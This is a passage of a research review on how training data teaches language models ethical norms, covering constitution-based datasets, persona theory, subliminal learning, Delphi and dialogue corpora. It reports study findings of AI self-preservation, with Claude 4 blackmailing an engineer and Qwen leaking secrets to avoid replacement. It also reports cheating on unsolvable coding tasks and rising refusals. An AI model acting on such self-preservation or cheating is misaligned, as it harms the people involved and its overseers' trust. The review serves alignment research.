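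Training on near copies of a test also makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like these, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike those in its training scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

### Advice to someone else with a dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, Claude advised people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The AI system itself faced no dilemmas. In one conversation, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating the steps that are easy to reverse while keeping human approval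 for riskier ones.

| Text added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Amount | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same dilemmas with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people with a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

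Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. These results are surprising if models learn norms by taking part, because training on advice should then improve a model's advice but not its own conduct. But Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through full post-training, so it may only have needed to apply what it had learned there.

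To make the dataset, the researchers divided Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave, into sections. For each section, Claude generated scenarios, drafted a user request and revised it to make it more realistic. Claude then answered the request under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation alongside the section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better.

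Leaving out the revision of the requests raised the rate of misaligned choices to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out the final rewriting of the answers raised it to 19%, barely better than no training. The answers before rewriting were already ethical advice in the same format and on the same subjects, so format and subject can't have been enough. Kutasov and colleagues think the dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning, but the rewriting could also have made the advice more cautious or more respectful of human control. Having Claude make only one of these changes at a time when rewriting the answers could test these explanations.

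The advice may also be more similar to the tests than it seems. Before generating the scenarios, Claude received a summary of the problem the researchers wanted to fix, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The power-grid conversation is about how much an automated system should do without asking anyone, which is also an issue when an AI agent blackmails an engineer. If advice about family quarrels had worked equally well, we could be more confident that ethical reasoning in general improves a model's conduct.

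### Stories and documents about a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents, then on a small amount of ordinary conversation so that it could act as an assistant. In the first experiment, the documents were 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behaved in line with the constitution. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or imitated the tests, but the model trained on them made significantly fewer misaligned choices than one trained without them.

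A later set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) portrayed AI characters with good mental health. The characters set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thoughts and feelings. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations with users. Adding them to documents about the constitution reduced misaligned choices by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with using those documents alone.

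This is better evidence for the fiction hypothesis than the psychological experiments with human readers, because it concerns what a model does rather than how well people read faces. But we don't know what in the stories helped. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the psychological content matters, but admit that any stories about kind, ethical AI systems might work as well. In *Story Imprinting*, models adopted preferences that characters showed only through their manner, which suggests that inner monologue may be unnecessary. A researcher could test this by training models on two versions of each story, one with the character's thoughts and one without. The mixture with stories also seems to have contained more text overall, which by itself lowered the blackmail rate in other runs.

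The pipeline for producing documents about the constitution first listed about 100 types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. Claude then wrote documents of each subtype, revised them and scored them so that the researchers could discard the poor ones. Some documents deliberately criticized the constitution, as real commentary would. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might write about their country's constitution.

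Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The 19% is not good evidence that documents work much less well than advice, because these models had very little post-training and began with a far higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4, and the 65% and 19% cover only blackmail.

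Anthropic's instructions for writing the documents forbade any example of a real AI model breaking the constitution. The improvement therefore shows that developers don't have to add examples of violations to make a model behave better. But it is weak evidence against the contrast hypothesis, because the base model's pretraining data already included plenty of bad conduct.

### Documents against conversations

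To compare formats, the researchers turned documents about the constitution into conversations in which a user asked a suitable question and the assistant answered with a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the original documents were better than those trained on the conversations at recalling the constitution's contents and at not inventing things that aren't in it. On open-ended questions about values, they had only a slight advantage.

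Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model gets most of its facts from documents in pretraining, and that conversations mainly teach it how to use those facts. A model trained on unfamiliar claims in a conversation might learn that assistants make things up. But this comparison mostly measured knowledge of norms. Their models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. Those models had generally been trained on more documents, though, so the knowledge itself may not have caused the better conduct.

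Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared the two formats outside Anthropic. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on either about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as normal and beneficial, or a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. However, the first model had the advantage of much more training text, with 5.1 million tokens compared with 0.19 million.

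Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and judged the answers, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing. However, a separate comparison suggests that the content of the documents mattered, since a model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 55.7%, compared with 44.8% for one trained on documents about urban density.

The advantage of documents over conversations faded with further training on unrelated conversations. After 2,500 of these, the scores were 47.9% for documents and 41.7% for conversations. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is not a reliable difference. Concern for animals was evidently not a robust norm in this model.

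Anthropic's documents had a more lasting effect. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a small Claude model on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Three of the versions had already trained on documents about the constitution, and they kept their advantage over the fourth throughout. But this later training rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh's conversations had nothing to do with animals. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

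Variety in the later training also helped. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to conversations in which a user made a harmful request, and varied the system prompts more. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model improved faster on the honeypot evaluations, presumably because it learned that the same norms apply when tools are available.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026). They wrote a short list of good traits, then generated documents about Gemini having these traits and conversations in which it showed them, mostly while giving difficult advice. Their tests were unlike the training text. In one, a client with delusions tries over many turns to get a model acting as a therapist to agree with them. Training on the conversations improved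 results on all four alignment tests, and training on the documents improved results on most of them.

Google DeepMind's results with Gemini make it less likely that the methods work only on Claude, although Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, was testing its own model. The researchers needed weeks to get any benefit from documents, and early attempts severely damaged the model's general abilities. Their first successful documents taught Gemini to list the intended traits when asked, but not to show them reliably in conversation.

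### Documents that explain the examples

Examples of good conduct usually fit several principles. If a model is trained on a story in which an assistant keeps an employee's job search secret from his manager, it could learn to protect everyone's privacy, to help employees against managers, or just to avoid the word "recruiter". Training the model first on documents that explain the intended principle might help it learn which one the examples illustrate.

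Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents about an AI system that prefers some cheeses to others. In one set of documents, the reason was that good things should be affordable, and in the other it was a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, each copy applied the reason from its documents to subjects the conversations had not mentioned. The first preferred affordable art, clothes and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American views on economics and culture.

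This design is unusually clean because the two copies differed only in the documents they were trained on. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds. Copies trained on the documents but not on the conversations about cheese applied the values less widely, so the conversations also contributed.

The method worked for more serious norms too. Li and colleagues wrote a set of principles about self-preservation. The principles explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Li and colleagues turned these into 41 million tokens of documents and trained two Qwen models on them, then on simple conversations that followed the principles. They tested each model in a company's email system, where it discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking secrets.

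| Model | Misaligned choices before | Conversations with written-out reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on both the documents and the conversations had a much larger effect than training on either alone. This may help explain why OpenAI found little consistent benefit from Tice and colleagues' documents. OpenAI's model had no safety training, so it had been trained on few examples of good conduct for the documents to explain, and the documents were about particular dilemmas rather than principles.

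The advantage of documents may shrink when developers train on many more conversations. With up to 80,000 of them, Qwen3-32B made almost no misaligned choices on this test, with or without training on the documents, if the conversations included written-out reasoning. A harder test might still show a difference. The principles also addressed the same temptation as the test, so we can't tell how well they would protect against other kinds of misconduct.

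Li and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons for rules helps, more directly than Kutasov and colleagues had. They wrote three sets of principles with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of why the rules exist, and one instead added more detailed rules of about the same total length as the explanations. They used the same amount of training text for each set.

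Explanations and detailed rules both made the models behave better, so a model can benefit from more instruction without being told the reasons. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. With bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time. Detailed rules lowered the rate to 12% and explanations to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This fits the moral-argument hypothesis, since a model that has read a rule's purpose should be less likely to apply the rule in a way that defeats that purpose.

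### The persona account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or *personas*, because it has to predict what real people, fictional villains and robots from films will say. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, which would explain why a story about a patient AI character could stop a model from blackmailing someone.

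The account could also explain why reasons seemed to help more than actions. Suppose a model initially gives equal probability to two characters, an honest one and an opportunist who behaves well when cheating looks risky. The honest character always declines to sabotage a rival, and the opportunist declines 80% of the time. A single example of declining raises the probability of the honest character only from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%. But if the honest character would give a careful ethical explanation 50% of the time and the opportunist only 10%, an example with such an explanation raises the probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. These invented numbers illustrate how an explanation could be stronger evidence of character than a good deed.

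Marks and colleagues cite several experiments in support. A model trained on documents stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German did so when told to act as Pangolin, without having seen any examples of Pangolin answering in German. Training a model to insert security flaws into code makes it broadly misaligned, but not if the user in the training examples asks for the flaws. The code is the same in both cases, but inserting flaws on request doesn't suggest a malicious character.

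If the account is right, developers should add stories about good AI characters, because the best-known AIs in fiction include villains such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Stories would be especially useful for teaching traits that are rare in people and in novels, such as comfort with being switched off. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 made more misaligned choices when the AI system in the test had a name other than Claude, which would be expected if part of its good conduct were tied to the Claude character.

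The account is hard to prove wrong, however, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained as a failed attempt to portray the assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest this explanation for a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 and then answered that this was incorrect, which few human characters would do. They don't claim that the account is complete, and a shorter version, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, adds that the account may become less accurate as post-training gets longer.

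Training a model on one good trait doesn't always bring the others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured the effects on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects (correlation 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity while it applied each value predicted them better (0.45). They also cite a study in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to flatter users and make mistakes. A developer who adds stories about kindness therefore can't tell from a description of kindness what else will change.

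### What machine-written text passes on

Language models wrote almost all the text in these experiments, and models trained on such text learn more than its subject matter. In one visible case, Google DeepMind wrote examples in which Gemini asked for clarification when a request was unclear, and the trained model then asked for clarification even about 1 + 1. Each example was reasonable, but there were too many of the same kind.

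The model that writes the training documents can matter even when the instructions stay the same. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write documents from the same templates. Llama scored 46.7% on the animal questions after training on Gemini's documents, 38.4% after Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% after Grok's. Gemini also graded the answers, which may have given its documents an unfair advantage.

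A model can also acquire a trait from another model's output even when nothing in the output refers to that trait, which is called *subliminal learning*. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

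Teacher models passed on bad conduct in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then had it write numbers. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times as often as students of well-behaved teachers. The figure was about 8% when the training data was instead the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered to keep only correct and harmless ones.

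An invented example with two internal numbers, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model's output on an unrelated task is 2a + b, and learning to prefer owls raises the teacher's a by 0.1, which raises that output by 0.2. A student that starts with the same a and b has to raise its output by 0.2 to match. Training changes a twice as much as b because a has twice the effect on the output, so a rises by 0.08 and b by 0.04. The student's a has moved most of the way towards the teacher's, so the student has acquired some of the preference for owls.

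Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a teacher and student start from the same internal numbers and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that takes a small step towards imitating it on any data can't move in the opposite direction, and will almost always move at least partly in the same one. In a model with different internal numbers, a change to the output on the unrelated task needn't have anything to do with owls. This fits the experiments, in which traits generally passed only between models with the same or closely matched origins. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that it is unclear how more complex ones would be passed on.

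This complicates the interpretation of Anthropic's advice dataset, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice and then trained on it. While writing, it had instructions to follow the constitution, much as the teacher had instructions to prefer owls. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from hidden signals rather than the ethical content. Claude also had such instructions when it wrote the earlier drafts of the answers, and training on those drafts hardly helped, so hidden signals probably don't explain most of the effect. But Claude had more of the constitution available when it rewrote the drafts, which might have strengthened any signal.

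A simple control would be to have Claude solve arithmetic problems with the same sections of the constitution in view, and train another copy on the solutions. If that copy also blackmailed less, the advice would explain less of the reduction. A second control would be to have an unrelated model write the advice. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's main result is less open to this doubt, because they trained Llama on documents written by Gemini.

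### Paying people to write

People could also write the text themselves. *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, November 2026) proposes that AI companies pay scholars and moralists from different traditions to explain in detail how they would approach hard cases. The writers would also play the assistant in long conversations, which produces text faster than writing essays. The main objection to machine-written documents is that they are less varied than human writing and have a recognisable style. Using human authors would also remove the risk of subliminal learning from a teacher model.

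The proposal suggests 2 gigabytes of text or more, roughly 330 million words, which would take one person about 1,500 working years to write at 1,000 finished words a day. But Kutasov and colleagues needed only 3 million tokens of advice, perhaps 2.3 million words, which 10 people could write in a year. Their ablation suggests that the text would also need good editing.

Writers from different traditions would often disagree about what to do. A model trained on their answers might learn where reasonable people differ, but the developer would still have to choose how the model should act in those cases. The cheapest useful experiment would have people and Claude answer the same user requests, train one copy of a model on each set of answers, and compare how the two copies behave on tests unlike either set.

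## Labelled moral judgements, corrective dialogue and simulated interaction

Before developers trained assistants on written principles, some researchers trained models directly to predict people's verdicts on particular acts. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known example, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, who were mostly white, educated Americans.

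### Delphi's textbook of verdicts

Each judgement attaches a short verdict to a short description, such as "rude" to talking loudly in a library. Delphi's developers started from a language model with 11 billion parameters that already did well on common-sense questions, and trained it to produce such verdicts for new descriptions. Delphi could often take context into account. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong.

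Delphi agreed with people on 92.8% of the judgements held back from training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), also reports 79.5% for GPT-4. The researchers conclude that models need explicit moral teaching because ordinary training leaves them with little moral sense.

These numbers overstate the difference because Delphi was trained on judgements from the same collection, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were given no examples. With only 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8%, so much of its deficit probably came from unfamiliarity with the format and the crowdworkers' habits. A fairer test used 259 situations that the researchers wrote by hand, adding or changing context step by step. Delphi scored 88.7%, and GPT-3's best score was 75.4%.

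Delphi also needed surprisingly few verdicts. A smaller version reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples, which is under 2,000 judgements, and 93.2% with all of them. Always giving the more common verdict would score between 50% and 66%, depending on the type of question. Pretraining had probably already taught the model a lot of what Americans think about phone calls, funerals and lawnmowers, since 2,000 verdicts seem too few to teach most of it. The verdicts then probably taught the model how to express what it had learned.

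The kind of example also affected accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on bare acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The copy trained on the mixture was more accurate (89.7% against 87.1%), even though the mixture was one-seventh the size of the set of bare acts. However, about 93% of the situations in the collection come with context, and presumably most of those in the test did too, so the copy trained on bare acts was tested mostly on examples unlike those it was trained on.

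The best evidence that the verdicts taught something general comes from ETHICS, the moral test on which Olmo 3 did little better than guessing. The researchers gave 100 practice examples from each part of the test to Delphi and to the model they had built it from. On questions about duties, where a model got credit only if it answered every case in a related group correctly, Delphi scored 49.6% and the original model 24.7%. Both had the same pretraining, so the difference comes from the verdicts.

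### Why Delphi contradicted itself

Delphi's answers could change for no good reason. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labelled torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, and gave a negative judgement only when the amount was $15 billion. Visitors to Delphi's website soon also found racist and sexist answers, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

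Delphi's most notorious answer was that genocide is okay "if it creates jobs". Nobody had taught Delphi this, and surely no majority of crowdworkers believed it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Delphi changed its verdict because creating jobs usually accompanies good actions. A person who knows that genocide is wrong also knows that jobs can't excuse it. Delphi had learned which verdicts tend to go with which words, which works well except when a question combines words that rarely occur together.

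Delphi showed another weakness in a test about human rights, in which the researchers combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.1% of those about economic groups such as the poor. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. So some of the apparent prejudice came from Delphi treating the statements as descriptions of the world rather than as norms.

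### The objection to averaging opinions

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better accuracy could not have fixed Delphi. Their main objection is that it treats the average opinion as correct. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox can be very close because the ox has an actual weight. They say morality has no such figure to check against, and majorities have approved of slavery. Societies change their moral views through argument, but people can't argue with an average opinion.

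Delphi's developers reply that they were describing people's moral beliefs, not endorsing them. The World Values Survey also reports what most people in a country think, and people don't generally accuse it of telling them what to think. Jiang and colleagues use almost the same comparison as the ox, with marbles in a jar, to explain why someone who believes in objective moral truth might welcome averaging. They take no side on whether such truths exist.

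The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing, because a survey shows who answered and how their opinions divided, whereas Delphi outputs only the verdict "it's wrong". Talat and colleagues are right that this reads as an instruction. An answer such as "about 80% of American crowdworkers disapprove" would avoid the problem.

They also object that the crowdworkers contradict one another, so their verdicts cannot yield a consistent ethics. This objection has a stronger reply, which is that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and then adjust both the intuitions and the principles until they fit, a method John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. The developers admit that Delphi performs only the first half of this method. In the later paper, Jiang and colleagues added a component that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten general moral rules, such as "do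 not kill". Accuracy rose by 3.7% on deliberately difficult situations and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

Averaging people's verdicts is less of a mistake for learning social norms than for finding out what is right, because a community's typical verdict is close to its norm. But a single verdict hides how much people disagree, and disagreement is Nichols's clue that a rule is local. Delphi answered that eating with the left hand is normal in India, which is the kind of error to expect from a model that has learned American verdicts without learning where they stop applying.

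Delphi only has norm knowledge, since it only makes judgements. Its developers did use it to influence the output of a story generator, which proposed several next sentences from which Delphi picked the most morally positive. Human raters found the resulting stories kinder and no worse written. The generator itself learned nothing from this, so without Delphi it would have written as before.

### A comic strip as a conscience

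An earlier project used far less text. *Goofus and Gallant* is a comic strip that has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since 1946. Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well, so every panel is already labelled. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained language models to distinguish Goofus's behaviour from Gallant's. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) reports that the text version of the collection contains 1,387 texts, with the boys' names replaced by pronouns so that a model can't simply learn that Goofus is bad.

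The best classifier was right about 90% of the time on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text without any further training. This fits the contrast hypothesis, because the comic shows the right and wrong way to behave in everyday situations. But the classifiers started from pretrained models such as BERT, which already contained some moral knowledge, so we can't attribute all of their accuracy to the comic.

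In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then used the classifier to guide agents in three small text games. In one, the agent is a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat up an informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. The violent route is shorter, so an agent rewarded only for finishing the game will tend to learn it.

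Adding a bonus for good behaviour to the game's own reward is difficult because the bonus has to be the right size. If it is too small, the agent still shoots the robber, and if it is too large, the agent may neglect the robbery and keep doing favours. *Policy shaping*, in which the agent learns the game from the ordinary reward and the classifier re-ranks its options at every step, worked better in the experiments.

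In a simplified example with invented numbers, the agent would shoot the robber with probability 0.6 and persuade him with probability 0.4. The classifier gives shooting a 0.1 chance of being acceptable and persuading a 0.9 chance. Multiplying gives 0.06 and 0.36, so after rescaling the agent persuades the robber 86% of the time. It still prefers actions that help it finish the game, because a useless action would have started with a probability near zero.

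Agents trained this way finished their tasks and chose more actions that people regard as decent. The norms carried over to a new setting, since the comic contains no bank robberies. However, the classifier labels a description of the act, and the wording can change the label. Crowdworkers wrote the descriptions, and one example for a shopper who eats a carrot in a grocery aisle was that he ate it "but it was gross", which leaves out whether he had paid.

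### Breach and repair

Verdicts and comic strips label an act but leave out what follows in real life, when someone objects and the person who broke the norm has to respond. ProsocialDialog, a dataset from 2022, contains conversations in which one speaker says something objectionable and the other steers them towards better behaviour. MoralDial, a project from the same period, built discussions in which a simulated user challenges a system's moral opinion and the system explains or revises it.

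*NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) added conversations in which the offender makes amends. GPT-4.1 wrote its 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean. In a third of them the speakers follow a norm, in another third somebody breaks one, and in the rest somebody breaks one and then repairs the damage.

The English repairs most often went from an explanation to an apology to compensation. In this constructed example, Priya mentions at a team lunch that John met a recruiter on Tuesday. John goes quiet and afterwards tells her their manager was at the next table. Priya explains that she thought he had told everyone. She apologises and offers to ask the others not to repeat it. John says he will speak to the manager himself and asks her to check with him next time.

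If the dialogue only showed the norm being broken, it would end when John goes quiet. The repair also shows that the news was John's to tell, that Priya's ignorance makes her less guilty but doesn't undo the harm, and that John decides what happens next. A model could learn all of this from the text, but it could also learn the unwanted lesson that a leak does little harm because a good apology always puts things right. Training text in which some apologies fail might prevent that.

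Repairs differed by language. The most common sequence began with the apology in Chinese and with empathy in Korean, though each accounted for only about a third of the repairs in its language. GPT-4.1 wrote all the repairs, so they are better evidence of how it portrays the three cultures than of how people in them apologise.

To test the dialogues, Hong and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on a sample of them and another on the same amount of data from NormDial, an earlier collection with labelled norm violations. Both copies then continued 100 conversations from ProsocialDialog in which somebody had broken a norm. People who didn't know which copy had written which continuation preferred the first copy's in 82% of cases.

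That margin is far too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that the repairs were responsible. The training sample mixed all three types of dialogue, and the two collections had different authors. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini only on their violation-free dialogues. On ordinary English conversations, it still beat a copy trained on NormDial's violation-free dialogues 65% of the time, so the researchers' dialogues may simply be better written. To find out whether the repairs helped, the researchers could replace them with an equal number of unrepaired violations written by GPT-4.1 and run the ProsocialDialog test again.

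The preference is also about how well a model writes a scene, so a copy that can write a graceful apology for Priya might still leak John's secret itself.

### Practising in a simulated society

In all the dialogue work described so far, the model reads other speakers' conversations, but in simulated societies it takes part in the conversation. In one that Ruibo Liu and colleagues built in 2023, a model answers a question, neighbouring models rate and criticise the answer, and the first model revises it. Sotopia, a role-play environment from the same year, gives models characters and private goals, lets them talk, and has another model score the conversation, partly on whether the characters kept secrets and followed social rules.

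These methods are less interactive than they sound because the model is trained on transcripts, even if it originally produced some of the lines. In Liu and colleagues' approach, developers record the exchanges and then train a model on them. Later work with Sotopia likewise trained a model on the highest-scoring conversations. The simulation provides text that would be hard to find elsewhere, such as a poor answer followed by the objection and a better attempt.

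The neighbours can also pass on only the norms they have. If they are all similar language models, they will probably share the same blind spots, and a model that pleases them may have learned their preferences rather than anything about people. A developer who selects conversations only by whether a character reaches her goal could teach deceit, because a character who lies convincingly is more likely to succeed.

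### Rewarding good traits directly

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether rewarding good conduct in some situations would improve it in others. They had a language model write realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects, each designed to test one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction. Every conversation came with a list of what a good answer should do and avoid.

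In one of their test conversations, a student had lost the data from a lab experiment, the report was due in 45 minutes, and she wanted something honest that wouldn't ruin her grade. The ordinary model suggested including made-up but typical values, labelled as illustrative. The model trained on good traits told her not to invent numbers, to hand in an incomplete report and to offer to redo the measurements.

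The trait conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the usual data. The table compares several versions with this baseline on tests not used in training.

| What the 5% contained | What the model earned rewards for | Unseen tests | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
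| Conversations on all subjects | Good traits | 53 on safety, honesty and health | Better on 44 |
| Health conversations only | Good traits | 19 unrelated to health | Better on 17 |
| Everything except health and science | Good traits | 10 on health | Better overall |
| Conversations on all subjects | General helpfulness | 10 of various kinds | No significant gain |

The second row shows the most striking result. After practising good conduct only in conversations about health, the model cheated less on programming tasks that had no honest solution, and its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The gain can't come from having seen similar programming tasks with the right answer attached, which is the explanation people usually suspect when a trained model does well on a test.

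Across all 53 tests, the average gain was 9.1 percentage points, though the model got significantly worse on three. On the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, the gain was 3.6 points. So the improvement extends to ordinary use, but it looks smaller there than on artificial tests, where a model may detect that it is being tested.

The trained model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday requests and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. The extra refusals don't account for the whole improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when scored only on the questions that both models answered.

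Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested the norms by telling both models to play a medical adviser who gives bad guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trained model's from 0.46 to about 0.34. Both improved by a similar amount when told to play a careful adviser, so the trained model hadn't simply stopped following instructions.

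OpenAI's researchers also trained models further on bad medical advice, a known cause of emergent misalignment. Scores on three broader alignment tests fell by 0.27 to 0.46 for a model without reinforcement learning, but by only 0.07 to 0.16 for the one rewarded for good traits. Those rewards may not explain the difference, because the comparison model had missed all of the reinforcement learning, not just the 5% about good traits, and the researchers say that any long course of it might have had a similar effect. The result therefore doesn't establish that practice makes a norm more robust than reading does, although Tice and colleagues' documents had given no consistent protection against emergent misalignment.

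### Whether taking part adds anything to reading

The closest evidence on this question is in the last row of the table. That model practised on the same conversations as the model in the first row and also received feedback on its own answers, but the feedback rewarded general helpfulness, and the model's conduct on the unseen tests didn't measurably improve. So meeting these situations and practising on them wasn't enough without feedback on conduct.

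Both models took part, so this still doesn't compare taking part with reading. A model that had only read the best answers might have done as well. Anthropic's ethical advice and Lu and colleagues' scenarios with critiques both helped without anyone scoring the model's own attempts, so that possibility is worth taking seriously.

Practice should add something to training on good answers alone, because those answers don't show the particular mistakes a model tends to make. If a model habitually mentions everything in John's calendar when asked for a full account of his week, training it on a thousand discreet emails by other writers may not change the habit, whereas penalising it each time it leaks information will. This argument is plausible, but present evidence does not establish it.

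A direct test would train three copies of one model. The first would write its own answers to OpenAI's conversations and receive scores for good traits. The second would read the first copy's best answers. The third would read the best and worst answers side by side, with the reasons for the scores. If the first copy did better than both of the others on unseen tasks, writing answers and being scored on them would have taught it something that reading did not. If the third did as well as the first, the benefit would come from seeing mistakes corrected, and developers could include such corrections in a document.

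## When learned norms give way in tests of finished models

The experiments described so far changed a model's training and then measured its behavior. Researchers can also start from a failure in a finished model and look for a gap in the training data that would explain it. This gives weaker evidence, because any large corpus has so many gaps that one of them will seem to fit almost any failure. An explanation deserves more trust if it also predicts something nobody has checked yet.

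### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

The Claude 4 models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's staged test had evidently learned the norm against it. In a typical case, the model reasoned that using an employee's affair as leverage was "an ethical gray area" that might count as blackmail, then did it anyway because being deleted would stop it from pursuing its main goal.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the model's ruthlessness in the test. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded ruthlessness by accident. Ruthlessness might have spread from training on other tasks, such as programming. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on its expectations of how AI characters behave, many of which probably come from science fiction. They now think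 the gap was largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was conversations without tools.

The case against the other two explanations is that a small Claude model blackmailed less as reinforcement learning went on. But the experiment included only the part of that training that targets harmlessness, so it would have missed any ruthlessness the model learned from programming tasks. Better safety data and stories about good AI characters also reduced the blackmail. That is consistent with a gap in training, but extra training on good conduct could also have outweighed a bad incentive.

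In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under randomly chosen names than as Claude, which is more specific evidence of a gap. It still misbehaved quite often as Claude, though. An unfamiliar name may also make the scenario seem more like fiction, so the test doesn't show exactly why the name mattered.

The experiment with unused tools comes closest to testing the gap. Adding tool descriptions to harmful chat requests made scores on the honeypot evaluations improve slightly but significantly faster.

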